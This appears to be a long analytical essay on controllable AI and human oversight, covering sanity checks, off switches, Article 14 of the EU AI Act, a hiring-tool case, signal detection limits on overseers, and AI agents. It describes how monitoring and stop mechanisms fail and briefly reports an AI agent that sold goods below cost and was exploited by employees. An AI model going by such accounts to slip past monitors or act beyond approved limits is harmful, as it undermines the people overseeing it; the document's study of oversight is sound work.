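Since 2023, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger, three researchers at Austrian universities, have promoted an approach called Controllable AI. They consider current definitions of trustworthy AI too demanding, because they require explanations that developers cannot provide for many large networks. They instead assume that no AI system is reliable. Under their approach, a system must have controls that detect when it strays too far from its target or typical behaviour, and there must be a way to recalibrate it or shut it down when that happens.

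If testing or the power to stop an AI system can replace explanation, then explanation is only one of several ways to detect failure. A hospital that took this view would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in cancer detection to get an explainable tool. Kieseberg and colleagues compare AI to digestion, which scientists do not fully understand, although anyone can tell when it goes badly wrong. Their comparison also suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that a serious fault in an AI system could go unnoticed, just as a tumour in the bowel can grow for years without symptoms.

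One simple alternative to explanation is a sanity check, which rejects outputs that existing knowledge or a much simpler model shows to be wrong, such as a diagnosis of testicular cancer in a patient without testicles. Developers can also check the training data for bias or tampering, which may be easier than analyzing the inner workings of a complex model. They can also train a second model on different data and compare the two models' outputs.

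Other techniques limit what the system can do once something has gone wrong. A hard rule can block any decision that would injure someone, even if the network rates it best. A backdoor, or hidden means of access, can let staff regain control of a system that no longer responds properly, but an attacker who finds it could use it too. Organisations can also keep a non-AI alternative that is less exact but easy to explain. Kieseberg and colleagues stress that developers must plan for failure from the start rather than add these measures to a finished product.

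### A loan model with a scorecard

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within a year, and refuses anyone at 12% or above. It checks the estimate against a scorecard that a clerk could work out by hand. Everyone starts at 4%, and the scorecard adds 6 points for a missed payment in the past year, 6 if debt repayments take more than 40% of income, and 4 for less than a year in the current job. If the two estimates differ by more than 10 points, a loan officer decides the case. If the share of such cases jumps, the bank switches the network off and lends by the scorecard until staff have found the fault.

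| What has happened | Network | Scorecard | True risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data feed fails and the network misreads the blanks | 45% | 4% | 5% | Caught: the officer approves the loan |
| The network adds 4 points for everyone from one district | 13% | 10% | 9% | Missed: the bank refuses a good applicant |
| Staff type an extra zero in the applicant's income | 5% | 4% | 15% | Missed: both estimates use the wrong income |
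| A recession makes defaults more common | 7% | 8% | 14% | Missed: both estimates reflect better times |
| The network detects that the applicant's business is failing | 30% | 8% | 28% | False alarm: the officer reviews a good estimate |

The check does guarantee something. Whenever the bank acts on the network's estimate without review,

|network − true risk| ≤ 10 + |scorecard − true risk|

so the network's error is at most 10 points larger than the scorecard's. This rules out wild errors when the scorecard is roughly right, but it guarantees little when the scorecard is badly wrong. The bank could choose a margin narrower than 10 points and catch more errors, but its officers would also have to review more good estimates. With a margin of zero, the network would add nothing to the scorecard.

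The biased network is the most worrying case in the table. Even if people in the district repay their loans as well as anyone else, the bank will refuse every applicant there whose estimate should have been between 8% and 12%. Because a bias of 4 points will not trigger the check by itself, the bank has no reason to switch the network off, though it could do so at any moment.

A different test could find this bias without explaining the network. The bank could compare the network's average estimate with the scorecard's in each district, and over thousands of applicants a gap of 4 points would stand out. However, somebody has to think of comparing districts, and an explanation that listed the district among the network's main factors might prompt that. The comparison would also fail if the scorecard had the same bias. For instance, both models might penalise people who have recently changed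 jobs, including some who did so for good reasons and have never missed a payment.

Even a perfect check would not always satisfy the law. Shen notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to identify the main factors behind the decision.

### What a record and an off switch can justify

The failure of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 illustrates the difference between relying on a good record and relying on the power to stop. Durán describes how part of the rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. During the Ariane 5 flight, the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit number, but the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and began to break up. Its self-destruct mechanism then blew it up to protect people on the ground.

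The software's record did not justify trusting the rocket to reach orbit, but the self-destruct mechanism gave people nearby some reason to trust that the rocket would not fall on them. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, these were two different contracts. The power to stop a system can justify trusting it not to do serious harm, if the halt is safe and comes in time. It cannot justify trusting the system to do its job well, so a hospital that can switch off its CT tool still needs test results to know whether the tool finds bleeds.

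Kieseberg and colleagues might not object, since they do not claim that control makes a system reliable. But trust, as defined at the beginning, is compatible with expecting failures, and trustworthiness includes the people and institutions around a system. The loan network with its scorecard and officers could therefore deserve trust even if the network alone did not. How much trust it deserved would still depend on test results showing how well the scorecard and officers catch errors.

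Ariane 5 also shows that a good record may not cover new conditions. Durán proposes stating the conditions under which a system is reliable. A face recognition system that worked well before the COVID-19 pandemic might misidentify people in surgical masks, so users should consider it reliable only for uncovered faces. This works if people know which changes matter. Everybody can see a mask, but Ariane 5's engineers did not check whether the old software could handle the new rocket's velocities.

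Monitoring can reveal unexpected changes, but only if the checks do not depend on the same outdated assumptions. In the loan example, the scorecard fails in the recession along with the network. Knowing how a system works can reveal its limits before anything goes wrong. An engineer who understood how the Ariane software stored velocities could have predicted the failure without a test flight. Durán points out that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have found it too.

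### Deciding what counts as an error

Testing and monitoring both require a standard of correct behaviour. Someone has to decide what counts as success in Shen's contracts, and Kieseberg and colleagues can detect a deviation only by comparing the system's behaviour with such a standard. The standard is easy to find for some tasks, such as lending, where a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid.

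People can recognise some wrong answers without knowing the right one. A bank can be suspicious of an estimated 45% risk of default for someone with a steady job and little debt without knowing the exact risk. Such checks are less useful for open-ended work. If a language model summarises a patient's notes, software can check that every drug in the summary also appears in the notes, but it is much harder for software to check whether the summary leaves out a remark that should have worried the doctor.

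Using a doctor's judgment as the standard is also difficult because the model may be right when the two disagree. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that people should believe whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* objects that the answer may depend on how broadly people measure reliability. A model might beat doctors on average but do worse than they do for children, or beat the average doctor but not the one treating the patient. A hospital can make some of these comparisons with more detailed tests, but it still has to decide which one matters for the patient.

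Sometimes people disagree about the standard. Shen notes that there are dozens of ways to define fairness, some of which contradict one another, but would still rather define the contract first and then build a model to fulfil it. Shen also accepts that someone who understands how a model works may see that it is unfair before they can say which definition it violates. This is an advantage of explanation, since people often discover what they object to only when they see a particular case.

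### Human decisions are hard to explain too

Kieseberg and colleagues support their approach by comparing AI with people. Many human decisions happen subconsciously, so people often cannot explain how they reached them. Society mostly checks that these decisions are more or less right. When they aren't, it corrects the process or ensures that the person responsible "faces consequences". Demanding explanations from AI therefore holds it to a higher standard than people.

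Human explanations can be inaccurate too. A loan officer who refuses an applicant can always give a reason afterwards, but it may not be what influenced the decision. Ruling out AI because its explanations are unreliable would be inconsistent if human explanations were no better.

However, asking people for reasons has uses beyond finding out what caused a decision. A loan officer who says she refused an application because of a missed payment commits herself to a rule, and her manager can check whether she applies it to other applicants. Knowing they may have to defend their decisions also gives people a reason to take care. A model has no such motive, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

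Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that existing accounts of opaque AI, including Durán and Formanek's, do not fit easily with how trust among scientists works.

Defenders of Controllable AI can reply that a model is easier to examine than a person in one respect. The bank can run its network on the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's district, to see how the district affects the result. Nobody can run this test on a loan officer, who may sincerely deny that the district mattered even if it did. The bank can then retrain the network, and the correction will affect every later decision.

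But the bank has to want to find the problem, and a network does not suffer when it treats applicants unfairly. So if we accept opaque human decisions partly because we can punish the people who make them, an opaque model needs people who can be punished in its place. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* holds that people who use a system or have an interest in its results cannot assume the results are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. For the loan network, that means naming someone at the bank who must look for bias within the scorecard's margin and who will be held accountable if they do not.

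## The case for requiring both, and how the EU AI Act writes it

The basic argument for requiring AI systems to be both understandable and stoppable is that the people overseeing them must be able to recognise when a system goes wrong and have the power to do something about it. For example, an employee who checks the bank's loan network for bias cannot help applicants from a district it penalises if she discovers the penalty but cannot change the network's decisions, or if she can switch the network off but never notices the penalty.

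Some simple arithmetic makes the argument more exact. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. An overseer notices a share *n* of these errors and manages to correct a share *c* of those she notices. She also wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs. The share of cases that end up wrong is then

e(1 − nc) + (1 − e)w

If either *n* or *c* is zero, oversight removes no errors, however high the other is. With an error rate of 5%, an overseer who notices 60% of errors, corrects 90% of those and wrongly overrides 2% of good outputs lowers the error rate to 4.2%. If she wrongly overrides 3% of good outputs, the rate rises to 5.15%, and the bank would have fewer errors without her.

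Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add two conditions about the overseer's state of mind. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to see a risk and to know what would reduce it.
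- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars through an uneventful shift may be unable to keep her mind on the task.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions could use an override to push down applicants of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a responsible person who also wants to do the job properly. Overseers also seem to connect responsibility with knowledge and power. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

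Responsibility is also central to the idea of "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough, since the job might consist of pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system.

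Tracking is a requirement on how the system ordinarily behaves, so an off switch cannot satisfy it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as how closely the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, beyond any causal link between them. If the bank decides that an applicant's district should not count, a network that tracks the bank's reasons will stop using the district.

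Gaube and colleagues define human oversight more practically, as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice a bad output. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the person corrects errors, leaves good outputs alone, and may achieve better results with the system than either could alone.

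These accounts make a strong case that effective oversight needs both understanding and power, but a weaker one that it needs an explanation of every output and a stop button. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer can be ignorant of some aspects of a system, and they treat explanations as one way to improve her knowledge. They also think that a factory robot may need a stop button, but that overriding a recommendation and reporting the problem may be enough for a tool that assesses university applications. The argument supports making understanding and power conditions for trust only where a system needs an overseer. If a system's errors are rare and harmless enough, a good test record may suffice.

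### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and safety components of products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the human oversight requirement as it has stood since 27 July 2026.

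Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively during use. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI model can help a human overseer but cannot replace one. An inspection before launch is not enough, because oversight must be possible while the system is in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies to intended uses and to misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as ranking applicants for office jobs with a tool meant for warehouse jobs. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness, so a provider cannot offer a stop button in place of a test record.

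Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider could build a screen that hides an applicant's score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion, or tell employers to have recruiters read a sample of applications without scores.

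Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too much
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

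Sterz and colleagues match this list to their conditions. Items (a) and (c) provide epistemic access, items (d) and (e) require causal power and self-control, and item (b) involves epistemic access and self-control. The list has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, though the Act's penalties give companies a reason to take oversight seriously. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. An overseer who cannot see that someone typed an applicant's experience as 1 year instead of 11 may interpret the resulting score correctly and still be misled.

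All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues conclude that not every system will need every measure and that the choice depends on the case. A provider might argue that a tool that only makes suggestions needs an override but no stop button. The final text requires less understanding than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system. Its requirement for stopping is stricter, because the proposal included the stop button but not the safe state.

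Item (c) comes closest to requiring providers to explain outputs, but it mentions only the interpretation tools and methods "available", and only as an example of what to take into account. The Act could therefore allow a model that nobody can explain in detail, if overseers know its limits and can interpret its outputs correctly. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes the stricter view in a non-binding guide that the design must let people interpret a system's reasoning as well as its results. Under that view, the provider of a black-box hiring tool would have much more to do.

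Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these two people are a gate rather than a switch, because the deployer cannot act without their confirmation. Their independence matters because if each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1%. But if two faces look very alike, both may well make the same mistake. The draft European standard on human oversight, which appears in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on the independence of reviewers and on technical means of blocking unreviewed matches.

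The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply there if a two-person check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence*, includes recruitment among the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. An employer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a recruiter make the final choice.

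Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for five warehouse manager jobs. A tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 according to how closely they resemble people who have done well in the job, and ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 40 applications. The employer's email system rejects anyone who scores below 30 as soon as the score arrives.

| Ability | What the recruiter needs to be able to do | What would fall short |
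|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Know that the tool is less accurate for foreign qualifications, and notice if hardly anyone with one reaches the top 40 | A brochure with a single accuracy figure |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Compare her own opinion with the tool's on applications she has read without seeing the scores | One slide in a training course |
| (c) Interpret the output | Know that the score measures resemblance to past employees, and that 72 is not meaningfully better than 70 | A ranked list that does not say what the score means |
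| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Invite the person in 212th place, or withdraw a rejection | An override button that has no effect on the emails |
| (e) Intervene or interrupt | Halt the scoring and everything that the scores trigger | A button that halts only the scoring |

To monitor the tool, the recruiter needs figures for the whole group of applicants as well as individual scores, because if the tool marks down foreign qualifications slightly, no single score will look strange. Gaube and colleagues call checking such figures systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of individual outputs. The employer could assign it to someone else, who would check the figures monthly and have the power to get the tool changed.

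Item (b) is the weakest of the five, because someone can be aware of automation bias and still have it. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", which would show recruiters outputs that the provider knows are wrong. In the warehouse example, the tool could put ten plainly unsuitable people into the top 40 during a test, and the employer could count how many the recruiter removes. The count would measure how well she catches errors, but only the kinds the provider thought to plant. The test would have to use invented applicants or take place before real decisions, so that nobody loses an interview because of it.

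AESIA suggests helping people interpret outputs by moving from general information to particular cases, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals. For example, the recruiter might learn from a counterfactual that an applicant who scored 54 would have scored 71 with a forklift licence. If the job does not involve a forklift, she has a good reason to ignore the difference. However, she cannot learn from a counterfactual about one applicant how the tool scores everyone else.

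An override is technically easy to provide, but the recruiter may hesitate to use it. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct a bias is to invite people with lower scores. Accountability rules can also discourage overrides. A recruiter who has to write a report every time she overrides the tool, but never when she follows it, may let a doubtful ranking stand because she cannot easily justify changing it. An employer could instead ask for reasons in a sample of both kinds of decision.

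### Stopping with the ranking half finished

Now suppose the recruiter notices that the tool has given low scores to everyone who took parental leave, and presses stop. By then, the tool has scored 250 of the 400 applications. The email system has sent 60 rejections, and another 20 are waiting to go out.

If the button halts only the scoring, the software still causes harm after it stops. The 20 emails go out anyway, and the recruiter's screen shows a ranking of 250 people that looks complete. The tool never assessed the other 150 applicants, who may appear at the bottom with a score of zero or not appear at all. If it worked through the applications in order of arrival, everyone who applied late is at a disadvantage.

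In a safe state, no existing score would affect anyone further unless a person decided it should. The waiting emails would stay in the queue, and the screen would mark the ranking as incomplete or hide it. The 150 remaining applications would appear as unscored. The system would keep the applications and a record of the scores, so that staff could find the fault and identify the 60 people the system had already rejected. Every applicant would wait for the same alternative procedure. If the recruiter read only the unscored applications by hand and kept the other scores, she would be judging two groups by different standards, one of which she knew was faulty.

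Halting the tool can also do harm. Reading 400 applications at five minutes each takes more than 33 hours. If the employer has no staff to do this, the recruiter will feel pressure to turn the tool back on before anyone has repaired it, and applicants who need a quick answer may take another job. Making the stop safe therefore includes planning who will do the work afterwards.

Even a perfect halt does not undo the 60 rejections. The employer has to reverse those under item (d) by writing to the applicants and considering them again, and some may no longer be available. If the email system had waited three days before sending each rejection, the recruiter might have caught the fault while every decision was still reversible. The draft standard that DIN published has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, on the transition to a safe state, and on the time available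 to react.

### The duties around Article 14

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy, and the human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups. AESIA connects this duty with Article 14, arguing that people cannot monitor a system without understanding how it works. Without this information, the recruiter in the example would have no reason to look out for foreign qualifications.

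Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The recruiter would lack authority if her manager routinely cancelled her overrides. The employer must also monitor the tool, following the instructions for use. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

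Lawyers and regulators disagree about how much else the employer has to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must design oversight measures and describe them to deployers, but that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to implement them. AESIA's guide says deployers must implement them. The Act gives this reading some support, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures. But *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this general duty does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. If so, an employer could leave most of a tool's oversight controls unused without clearly breaching the Act.

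Article 20 covers faults that affect more than one deployer. A provider with reason to believe that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The recruiter can stop the ranking of 400 people, but the same fault may be affecting applicants at hundreds of other companies. Only the provider can address the fault at all of these companies at once, and it depends on deployers to report what they find.

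Under Article 86, a job applicant rejected with the help of an Annex III system can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She might learn that the tool ranked her 212th and that nobody read her application. This would not explain how the model arrived at her score, but it would be enough for her to ask for a human review.

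EU data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the credit company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it wanted to protect trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

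The ruling endorses the kind of counterfactual that AESIA recommends, though Rudin's objection that several different changes might have reversed the decision still applies. The right also depends on whether a decision counts as automated. The 60 rejections in the example probably do, since no person was involved. It is less certain that rankings do, but Baum and Laux note that the court held in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

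Data protection law and Article 14 also approach human involvement differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a natural reading it matters whether a person takes part in the decision. An employer might try to satisfy it with a recruiter who approves every rejection unread, but that recruiter would not be an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense. They think an overseer who is not involved in every decision may protect applicants better than someone who approves them all.

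### Where the law stands in December 2026

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the new timetable. Duties for Annex III systems, such as the hiring tool, start on 2 December 2027. Duties for Annex I systems, which are products such as medical devices and machinery, or their safety components, start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

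Gardhouse and colleagues report that late technical standards were a key reason for the delay. The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on European standards bodies to work out the details. Companies do not have to follow a standard. But if the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

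DIN, the German standards body, published the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, for public enquiry on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. The draft distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, and it has a clause on testing for automation bias. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, a single planned standard covered human oversight, logging and transparency, but human oversight now has its own document.

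Who writes these details is controversial. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the committee responsible draws its members largely from industry, and universities and civil society participate little because they lack money or do not know about it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced in late November that she had taken up the matter with the Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

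On 19 May 2026, the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and it accepted comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements themselves. It also acknowledges that guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

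### How effective is effective enough?

Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying how effective it has to be. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool plants 50 errors in a test and recruiters catch 35 of them, or 70%. Nothing in the Act determines whether this is enough. The test is also imprecise, since with only 50 errors the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%.

Sterz and colleagues describe paragraph 4 as a loose collection of items. The stop button is very specific, for example, while "properly understand" leaves much open to interpretation. They worry that standards bodies may have to guess what effectiveness means, and that a court may later disagree. For most high-risk systems the provider judges its own compliance, so a company that benefits from a low threshold would often be the first to set the threshold.

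One reply is that a single threshold would make no sense. Catching 70% of errors may be acceptable for interview invitations if somebody also checks the rejections, but it would be terrible for an insulin pump, one of AESIA's two examples, where a missed error can kill. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their own definition by arguing that different situations require different levels of knowledge and power. Baum and Laux add that nobody has an independent measure of what is "safe enough", and that the effect of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and setting.

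This is a good reason not to put a single number in the Act, but it doesn't rule out numbers altogether. Gaube and colleagues' definition suggests a way to set them, because it measures oversight by the harm it prevents. A standard for hiring tools could require providers to report how many planted errors recruiters catch, how many good outputs they wrongly override, and how many errors remain. Authorities could then compare products and raise the minimum as designs improved. These figures would be imperfect, but they would make it harder to call oversight effective just because someone had completed training.

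Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, regards this last problem as the main one. Regulators can see that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she would really catch an error, and experiments on automation bias give reason for doubt. He suggests that a provider could show its confidence by promising to pay if oversight fails. For work worth *v*, if the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the promised payment *L* fully compensates the client on average only if

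L ≥ v / θ

If the work costs €10,000 and has a 50% chance of proving the failure, the payment would have to be at least €20,000. But courts may refuse to enforce a payment well above the actual loss, because they regard it as a penalty. The provider also has to be able to afford it. And in hiring, the contract would be between the provider and the employer, while much of the harm falls on applicants, who are not party to it. Such promises could help employers choose a supplier, but they cannot replace tests that a regulator can check.

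### Agents

An AI agent takes actions over many steps through tools, accounts or machines. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine one that manages a whole recruitment process, with broad discretion over how it filters candidates and which tools it uses to examine their credentials. In their view, Article 14 assumes both that overseers can follow what a system is doing in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt the system or reverse its actions. They argue that this kind of control is hard to establish over such an agent.

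Both assumptions can fail. An agent may act faster than anyone can read, or divide the work among other agents. To specify the trigger for an automatic kill switch, someone has to foresee the dangerous event. A system can be returned to an earlier safe state only if one exists, and an agent that has already sent job offers cannot simply take them back. The provider may not understand the agent well, because it often builds on another company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure rules too general to supply the missing information.

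An AI agent can fail without making one obvious error. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, and it lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and did not recognise that they were exploiting it. An overseer who looked at one sale at a time might have approved many of them. A later version added a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in Anthropic's offices improved, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. An AI supervisor would not be enough under Article 14 in any case, because it requires human overseers.

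Baum and Laux see anticipatory oversight as a partial answer, if people revise the limits as they see how the agent behaves. A recruitment agent might be allowed to collect and summarise applications but need approval to reject anyone or make an offer. This requires less foresight than a kill switch with a trigger for every possible fault, because the employer only has to list the actions that would be hard to reverse. However, the limits do not prevent harm from the actions that remain allowed. If the agent leaves something important out of a summary, the person who approves the rejection may not know.

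The draft standard has a clause on cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Article 14 requires oversight measures that fit a system's autonomy, which gives authorities grounds to demand tighter limits for agents than for a ranking tool.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act is poorly suited to agents. But once its duties apply, the oversight requirement will make it unlawful for a provider to put an agent that nobody can oversee effectively on the EU market for hiring. This would not ban agents in general, since many do other work and are not high-risk. It would make some of them less profitable, because an agent that has to ask for approval saves its user less time. The rule might not keep an unsuitable hiring agent off the market, because in most cases no authority has to approve a high-risk system before companies start using it.

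## Whether human overseers notice errors in time

The powers that Article 14 requires are useful only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. How hard this is depends largely on how many outputs she has to check and how rare the errors are.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A team of overseers reviews every decision, catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. Each day the team catches 70 errors, misses 30 and raises 495 false alarms, so about one flag in eight is correct. At 30 seconds per decision, the reviews take about 83 hours a day, full-time work for more than ten people. A single overseer working eight hours could review 960 decisions and would catch about 7 of the day's 100 errors.

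### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for intervening

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. The overseers' hit rate, the share of wrong outputs they flag, is 70% here, and their false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs they flag, is 5%. Both rates depend on sensitivity, meaning how well the overseers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and on response bias, meaning how much evidence of an error they need before they flag an output.

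The simplest version of the theory assumes that the suspiciousness of outputs follows a bell curve, an idea that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* traces to Gauss's work on errors of measurement. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the curves for wrong and correct outputs overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

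d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the team above, d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. If sensitivity stays the same and only the threshold moves, the daily results change as follows.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44% | 1% | 44 | 99 | 31% |
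| As in the example | 70% | 5% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| Low | 90% | 19% | 90 | about 1,860 | 5% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with overturning a correct decision. Suppose every flag overturns the decision. If the two do equal harm, all three thresholds are worse than having no overseers, because the system alone makes only 100 errors a day. If a missed error does 10 times as much harm, the high threshold is the best of the three, and if it does 50 times as much, the middle one is. A mistaken flag does less harm if it only sends the decision to a second reviewer, but that takes more time.

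Telling overseers to be more careful may only lower their threshold for flagging errors, so that they catch more errors but also raise many more false alarms. Raising their sensitivity to 3 would let them catch 75 errors with only 99 false alarms. Overseers need better evidence to reach that sensitivity, and Gaube and colleagues point out that they must also notice it and interpret it correctly.

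### Attention, skill and incentives

If an AI system gets 1% of decisions wrong and an overseer spends 30 seconds reviewing each decision, the overseer will encounter an error about once every 50 minutes. People are bad at watching for errors this infrequent. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight often involves long periods of passive monitoring, during which attention declines.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* that organisations often automate a task because a machine does it better than people, and then ask a person to check the machine and take over when it fails. That person no longer practises the task every day, but needs more skill than before because the remaining cases are often the hardest.

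Studies of colonoscopy disagree about how quickly doctors' skills fade once they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of colonoscopies before the period, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The rate hardly changed for the six experienced doctors.

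The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the Norwegian study's 95% confidence intervals for both groups (0.79 to 1.34 and 0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss of that size, but not against a smaller one. It is less reliable for the inexperienced doctors, because three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was gone. Neither study shows what happens to people who rely on AI for ten years, or who never learned to work without it.

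Incentives can also discourage overseers from looking for errors. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If an overseer has a target of 120 decisions an hour, spending five minutes investigating a suspicious one puts them ten decisions behind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked but critical dimension of oversight.

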